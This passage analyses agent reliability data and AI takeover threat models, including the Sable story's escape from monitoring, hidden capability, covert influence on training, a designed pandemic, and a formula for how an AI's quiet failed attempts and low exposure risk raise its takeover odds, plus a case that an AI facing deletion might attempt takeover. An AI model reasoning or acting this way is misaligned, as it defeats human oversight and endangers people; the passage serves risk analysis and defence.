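More data have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new suite was 5 hours 20 minutes. A METR researcher who replied to Moss gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, apparently for the same model, which makes the ratio about 0.13. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its method had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the 80% horizon stayed the same, this would raise the ratio to 0.16 at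 most, still half of what Ord's formula predicts. The evidence is still weakest for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest.

### Running the same task twice

METR runs most agents on each task several times, and Zhao used these repeated runs to look for changes in the failure rate within a task. If the rate is constant, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice should equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The long run should do better than that if the failure rate falls as the agent works, because its second hour is then safer than a fresh first hour, and worse if the rate rises.

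Zhao found no clear evidence in any of the main analyses that any model's failure rate falls. When Zhao compared runs made at different times, the rate appeared to rise for the five most capable models in METR's older data, as one would expect if errors lead to more errors. The newer data were less clear, with the rate appearing to rise for three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, the rate did not clearly rise for any of the ten leading models.

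Zhao lists several assumptions that the data can't confirm. The most important is that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, agents will do worse on them even if nothing changes while they work. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao checked the proofs but says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical work.

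An agent's repeated runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, a finding that needs fewer assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that the runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría, also cited by Zhao, compared the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in one attempt with the length at which it has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. Under Ord's formula, the second length would be a quarter of the first, but METR's data gave a little over two-fifths.

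An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail again if it starts over, much as programs by different programmers failed on the same inputs. Many of its failures seem to come from a part of the task that it can't do or doesn't understand, rather than from random slips. Trying again helps with slips, but for other failures the agent has to work out why the first attempt failed so that it can try something different.

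### A 32-step test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

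If the steps were independent and equally difficult, these results would imply that the earlier version got through each step 96.3% of the time and the newer one 98.4%. With ten runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs of a second simulated test that no model had completed before.

The steps were probably not equally difficult. At a constant success rate of 96.3% per step, the first version's unfinished runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they got through about 18. Later steps may have been harder, or some runs may have ended because the agent reached its compute limit.

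These percentages also include retries, which makes them hard to interpret. Let *q* be the chance that an agent makes a mistake at a step and *r* the share of its mistakes that it notices and repairs. Its net reliability per step is

1 − *q*(1 − *r*)

An agent that makes a mistake at 1.6% of steps and never repairs one has the same net reliability, 98.4% per step, as an agent that makes a mistake at 16% of steps and repairs nine out of ten. Both would complete about 60% of 32-step runs. If mistakes became impossible to repair, the first agent would still complete about 60%, but the second would complete 0.4%.

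If a test allows retries, completion rates can't distinguish these two agents, although only the first could be trusted with a plan that has to work the first time. Researchers could instead insert mistakes at chosen points and count how many each agent repairs. Zhao suggests doing this with repeated runs of the same task cut to different lengths, which would separate recovery from differences in difficulty and from the effect of earlier errors. To measure directly how much replanning helps, researchers could also compare a copy of an agent that must follow its first plan with a copy that can revise it.

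### Stronger systems

The weaknesses of today's models are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would be unable to do. Making models larger did not remove self-conditioning, but training them to think did. Sinha and colleagues say their findings apply to current models and might change with further training.

Success on today's tests is also limited evidence about a takeover. METR's tasks are self-contained, and Ord notes that they set loose limits on resources and involve no other agents, so nobody reacts to an agent's mistakes. METR also found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require vision, partly because of poor perception. As agents improve, METR expects their remaining failures to become more complex and take people more work to fix. If those failures are also harder for the agent itself to fix, recovery will not improve as fast as the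 overall success rate.

Reliability well above 50% is harder to predict. Suppose a system needs a 99% chance of completing a plan that would take a person a month of working time. Its 50% horizon would have to be about six working years under Ord's constant failure rate, or nearly 100 working years on Hamilton's curve with *k* at 0.6. Hamilton and Ord both say that the data can't show which type of curve is right at such high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, and its whole suite has 228.

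## Takeover scenarios in which the AI adapts: what a failed attempt costs

An AI that can fail and try again doesn't need a 99% chance of completing its first plan. Yudkowsky's emailed-DNA story contains no failures, but the story he and Soares tell in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains several. In that story, an AI called Sable spends three years running into obstacles and working around them.

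### Sable's setbacks

According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. Sable uses about 13,000 parallel lines of thought for the mathematics and the rest to improve its own thinking. After an hour it is thinking in a way that Galvanic's monitoring programs can't follow. It realises that it could get more done if it escaped, but it faces several obstacles.

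| Obstacle | What Sable does |
|---|---|
| It has no internet access during the test | It repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, so that Galvanic's next round of training builds them into the copies sold to customers |
| More training would change its goals, and it can't yet redesign itself | It puts off becoming smarter and replaces Galvanic's smaller public model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design |
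| Some military laboratories keep their AI projects off outside networks, so it can't sabotage them | It looks for a way to weaken human control everywhere, and chooses a pandemic |
| It still needs people to keep its infrastructure running | It designs a virus whose victims need AI-designed treatment, so that it can decide whom to save |

Sable also tries several ways to reach the same goal. It can get computing power by stealing cryptocurrency, defrauding banks, blackmailing people or diverting chips from existing server farms. To gain access to biology laboratories, it bribes researchers, pays for questionable laboratories abroad, and promotes AI software and robots for laboratory work. During the pandemic, people devote every suitable chip to Sable-mini and accept robots in place of dead workers. Sable eventually learns how to improve itself without changing its goals. It then develops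 molecular machines in about a week of rapid experiments.

Much of this is replanning. Sable doesn't discover that it can't safely improve itself until it tries, and it settles on a virus months after its escape.

Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations and predict only the ending. They compare this to predicting the result of a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict which moves it will play. The comparison suits an AI that adapts, because Stockfish chooses each move after seeing its opponent's last one. But chess lacks most of the problems that plans run into elsewhere, because both players see the whole board and a piece always arrives on the square where the player puts it.

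In a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that each dramatic twist gives readers another chance to disbelieve the story. He objects most to Sable's ability to become much smarter by running on more chips at once, which he considers an unjustified assumption that suits the authors' views. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and a 40-minute video retelling* explains that the video's Sable runs as many separate copies that reason in ordinary text, much like today's language models. The story can therefore work without the ability Alexander objects to, though this doesn't show that the rest is likely.

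The story is deliberately slow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which might easily have taken it straight to superintelligence. Sable would then have faced fewer obstacles, and people would have had fewer chances to catch it.

### A thousand plans at once

In an online discussion in 2026, one commenter compared an AI's planning to computer chess. Human players tend to choose a line of attack and stay with it, but chess programs seem to switch aims from one move to the next. People need a simple grand strategy because large groups have to coordinate around it. Even a fairly weak AI has far more working memory than a person, so its plan might be a thousand plans at once. Another commenter imagined a separate plan for each country, with the first country to fall supplying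 data centres and weapons for the rest.

The first commenter also relayed a good reply, that this assumes planning takes an AI little effort. Today's agents are poor at medium-term planning and at recovering when plans go wrong, so the first AI able to threaten people might plan less than a human would. The record of today's agents gives this some support, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. But the exchange was about early, fairly weak systems, and a superintelligence might not have these difficulties.

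Running a thousand plans also makes it more likely that someone will discover at least one. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stay hidden is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The AI loses only one plan if investigators mistake the operation they discover for ordinary fraud, but it may lose them all if they trace the operation back to the AI.

### The price of a taxi

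*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) offers an account of power that includes both planning and adjustment. In its example, two people take a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can still get there. The money makes them more powerful because it lets them change their plan. On this account, called goal robust power, an agent is powerful if it can reach its goal in a wide variety of circumstances, including ones it can't foresee in detail.

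Some goals don't need this kind of power. Someone with all the ingredients at home can plan every step of making a sandwich. A chess player near the end of a game can often do the same, but in the opening there are too many possible replies to plan for, so good players try to control the centre of the board. They don't yet know how they will win, but a strong position will help against most of what their opponent might do.

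This combines the two views of what makes a plan robust. A planner can obtain money, skills and allies before knowing what will go wrong, as the Galileo spacecraft carried spare memory, and then use feedback to choose among them. But these resources only help if the planner learns of a failure in time to use them. Money for a taxi doesn't help a traveler who learns about the breakdown after the plane has left.

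Levinstein and Rushing list four abilities that such planning requires. The agent must distinguish how things are from how it wants them to be, judge how easily each plan could fail, work backwards from its goal to the conditions that must hold first, and break those conditions into smaller ones. In their example, the traveller tries the train first because a taxi will still be available if the train fails. Breaking the journey into smaller conditions also shows that the bus and the taxi both depend on traffic, while the train depends on the state of the track, so a traveller worried about traffic gains little from having both the bus and the taxi as options.

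None of this implies that an AI would want to take over. An AI whose goal was to calculate π might prefer to leave the chip factories alone and benefit from a healthy economy that kept producing better chips. Levinstein and Rushing are undecided about whether an advanced AI would seek control of resources that people need. They estimate a chance of about 25% that it would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

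### Multiplying the stages

One objection to long scenarios such as Sable's is that too many things have to happen. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver used this kind of reasoning to give Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

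Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that one source of error is failing to estimate each stage's probability as if all the earlier stages had already happened. People who know to do this still tend to adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose six obstacles are either all weak, so that an actor has an 80% chance of passing each, or all strong, so that the chance is 20%. If both cases are equally likely, each stage considered alone has a 50% chance, as in Silver's estimate. But the chance of passing all six is

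½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%

which is about eight times the figure for independent stages. An actor who has passed four stages has almost certainly met weak obstacles, so the chance of passing the other two is 64% instead of 25%.

Success at some stages of Sable's plan is evidence that it will succeed at others. If Sable steals a copy of itself from Galvanic without anyone noticing, Galvanic's security is probably poor, so Sable's later break-in there is more likely to succeed. The theft is much weaker evidence about whether Sable can design a virus.

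Another source of error is treating a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. Alternative routes raise the total chance a great deal unless they all lead to the same bottleneck. If there are *n* independent routes, each with a chance *q* of working, and all of them then require one further step with a chance *c*, the total is

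P = *c* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

With ten routes that each work 20% of the time, at least one works 89% of the time. If the further step works 30% of the time, the overall chance of success falls to 27%, and adding routes cannot raise it above 30%.

Sable has many routes to money, computing power and laboratories, but it also faces two bottlenecks. It succeeds only if Galvanic's monitoring fails during one overnight test and if nobody recognises for years that an AI is behind what is happening. The first condition is a bottleneck for Sable but not for AI in general, since other companies would be running their own tests. The second would affect every AI that tried to work in secret.

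People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make a story seem less likely by dividing it into more stages. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% will give a twenty-stage story at most a 12% chance, even if every stage is practically certain. The same habit exaggerates the chance of success when people list alternatives. Someone who gives every route at least 5% and counts sixty independent routes will conclude that there is at least a 95% chance that one of them works, even if none of them could.

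Yudkowsky recommends never estimating a probability by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities, and he saw no significant alternatives to the main path to success. Businesses estimate their sales in much the same way, by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total.

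Kaufman is right that multiplying the stages' probabilities is sound if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. For a takeover, the hard part is deciding which stages an AI could skip or repeat.

### Trying until someone notices

Suppose that an attempt at takeover succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *r* it fails in a way that exposes the AI and ends its chances. Otherwise it fails quietly, and the AI can try again. The AI succeeds on its first attempt with probability *p*, on its second with probability (1 − *p* − *r*)*p*, and so on. If it keeps trying until it either succeeds or is exposed, its total chance is

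P = *p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)²*p* + … = *p*/(*p* + *r*)

Quiet failures don't affect the final odds because they only delay the outcome. Sooner or later an attempt ends in success or exposure, and the odds of success to exposure are *p* to *r*.

| Chance of exposure per attempt, if 5% of attempts succeed | One attempt | Up to ten attempts | No limit | Average number of attempts with no limit |
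|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 5% | 38% | 83% | 17 |
| 5% | 5% | 33% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 5% | 19% | 20% | 4 |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

An AI whose attempts nearly always fail can therefore have an even chance of taking over, provided that its failures rarely expose it. If every failure exposes it, as in the bottom row, the AI needs a plan that works the first time.

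A superior planner could improve its chances by raising *p* or lowering *r*. If both start at 5%, either doubling *p* or halving *r* raises the total from 50% to 67%. Sable lowers *r* during Galvanic's test. According to the passages that AI in Context quotes, it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, but solved only easier problems because a proof would have attracted too much attention.

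The formula assumes that *p* and *r* stay the same, but both sides may learn from failures. If *p* stays at 5% but *r*, the chance of exposure, starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, the AI's total chance of success falls from 50% to 23%. If the AI learns instead, and *p* rises by five points each time while *r* stays at 5%, its total chance rises to 77%. An undetected failure helps the AI only if it can work out what went wrong before people discover the attempt.

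Retrying also helps less if all the attempts share a bottleneck, like the hundred plans that depended on one belief about an institution. Each plan had a 5% chance of working, or 10% if the belief was true. If the AI tried such plans one after another, with a 5% risk of exposure each time, its total chance of success would be 33%, compared with 50% if the plans were independent. The chance is lower because there is a 50% chance that the belief is false, and then none of the plans can work.

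### Friction and opponents

Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that takeover stories make *p* look too high. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that goes wrong in war, from broken equipment to false information. Elkus complains that in stories about AI, only humans meet friction. The machines in those stories depend on people to act for them, but the people always do what the machines want.

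Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone and depended on his secret services to tell him how Ukrainians would react. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict Putin. Elkus adds that Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to make the companies' software raise prices, and that American health officials failed to get the public to wear masks during Covid-19. He would prefer a black comedy in which swindlers cheat the AI and much of its data turns out to be fake. He accepts that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

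The mask example is the weakest of these, because the officials needed almost everyone to cooperate. An AI that needs only a few accomplices can ask many people and ignore those who refuse, as long as none of them report it. Putin's case is more relevant, since it shows that an actor can receive plenty of reports without getting real feedback. Sable-mini avoids layers of officials by talking directly to the public. An AI that talks to millions of people could also compare their accounts, which would help it catch individual liars but not errors that most people share.

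In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that people could ask their own AI systems how to stop a rogue one. He compares this to chess, where a person playing alone loses to the best software but has a much fairer game with powerful software of her own. Lee expects many customers to have copies of the most capable model, because the world has far more computing power than one copy could use efficiently.

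In the Sable story, Galvanic's customers run copies of Sable that recognise one another and work together. Lee's argument therefore requires AI systems that would side with the humans, not just many systems.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) points out that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus answers that alignment, giving AI the goals people intend, might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. His answer is plausible because a plot known to many AIs is hard to keep secret. If a hundred AIs know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one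 will. However, copies of a single model would not be independent and might all keep quiet.

In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that a small lead can have very large effects. A nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new ones dies out, shrinking to 13% of its original size after 100 generations, while one with 1.02 explodes, growing sevenfold over the same span. The analogy shows what a threshold would do if AI development had one. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that ChatGPT was almost alone in its class when it came out. However, rival chatbots appeared within months.

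Kraus also objects that the world around Sable hardly adapts. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but always blame human hackers, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. The story therefore assumes a very low *r*. Kraus sees each of Sable's obstacles as an opportunity to make takeover harder. AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could scan other systems' messages and memories for signs of a plot.

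Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the world could become somewhat safer in such ways. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could require laboratories to check DNA orders for known dangers, and that better internet security would leave AIs fewer places to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares say extra time will help only if people use it to change course. According to Kraus, they doubt that humanity responds well to shocks, a claim he thinks would take its own book to assess.

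### When the risk is worth taking

Attempting a takeover can be irrational even when the AI is likely to succeed. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover. The choice depends on how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative, how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would mind failing.

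In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to leave the country and live under a false name. Some failures would do her little harm. If she couldn't break in but nobody noticed, for example, she could go back to work as usual and perhaps try again. Other failures would end with her arrest.

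This fits the retry formula. Write *S* for the value the AI places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about getting there. Write *B* for the value of its best alternative and *F* for the value of an exposed failure. If quiet failures cost nothing and the AI can repeat its attempts, trying is worthwhile when

*p*/*r* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *B*)

The right-hand side is what the AI stands to lose divided by what it stands to gain. Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is 0, and 5% of attempts succeed. An AI that values its alternative at 90 should try only if the risk of exposure is below about 0.6% per attempt. If it values the alternative at 50, the limit rises to 5%, and at 10, to 45%. An AI that expects its owners to delete it might therefore attempt a takeover that will probably fail.

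Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk avoids these trade-offs by assuming that a superintelligence could take over very easily and in many ways. Failure then hardly matters, and an AI that dislikes one method can choose another. Bostrom imagines an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced a single paperclip. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by trying. If it had to give up something else it cared about, it might accept a little doubt about whether it had made the paperclip.

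In a LessWrong discussion of the framework, one participant answered an objection about the costs and risks of takeover by saying they were already covered by the assumption that takeover is very easy and very likely to succeed. That is correct, but the assumption still needs defending. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence would gain such an overwhelming advantage, especially if AI improves quickly, although he thinks people may well be able to prevent it. People can also influence an AI's choice by shaping what it wants or changing its options. For example, better monitoring raises *r*, and treating the AI well raises *B*.

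One commenter in the 2026 discussion expected the first takeover attempts to come from fairly weak AIs, because those will exist first. If such an attempt failed and people recognised it as an AI takeover attempt, later AIs would face better-prepared opponents, but if people mistook it for the work of human hackers, later AIs could try the same thing again.
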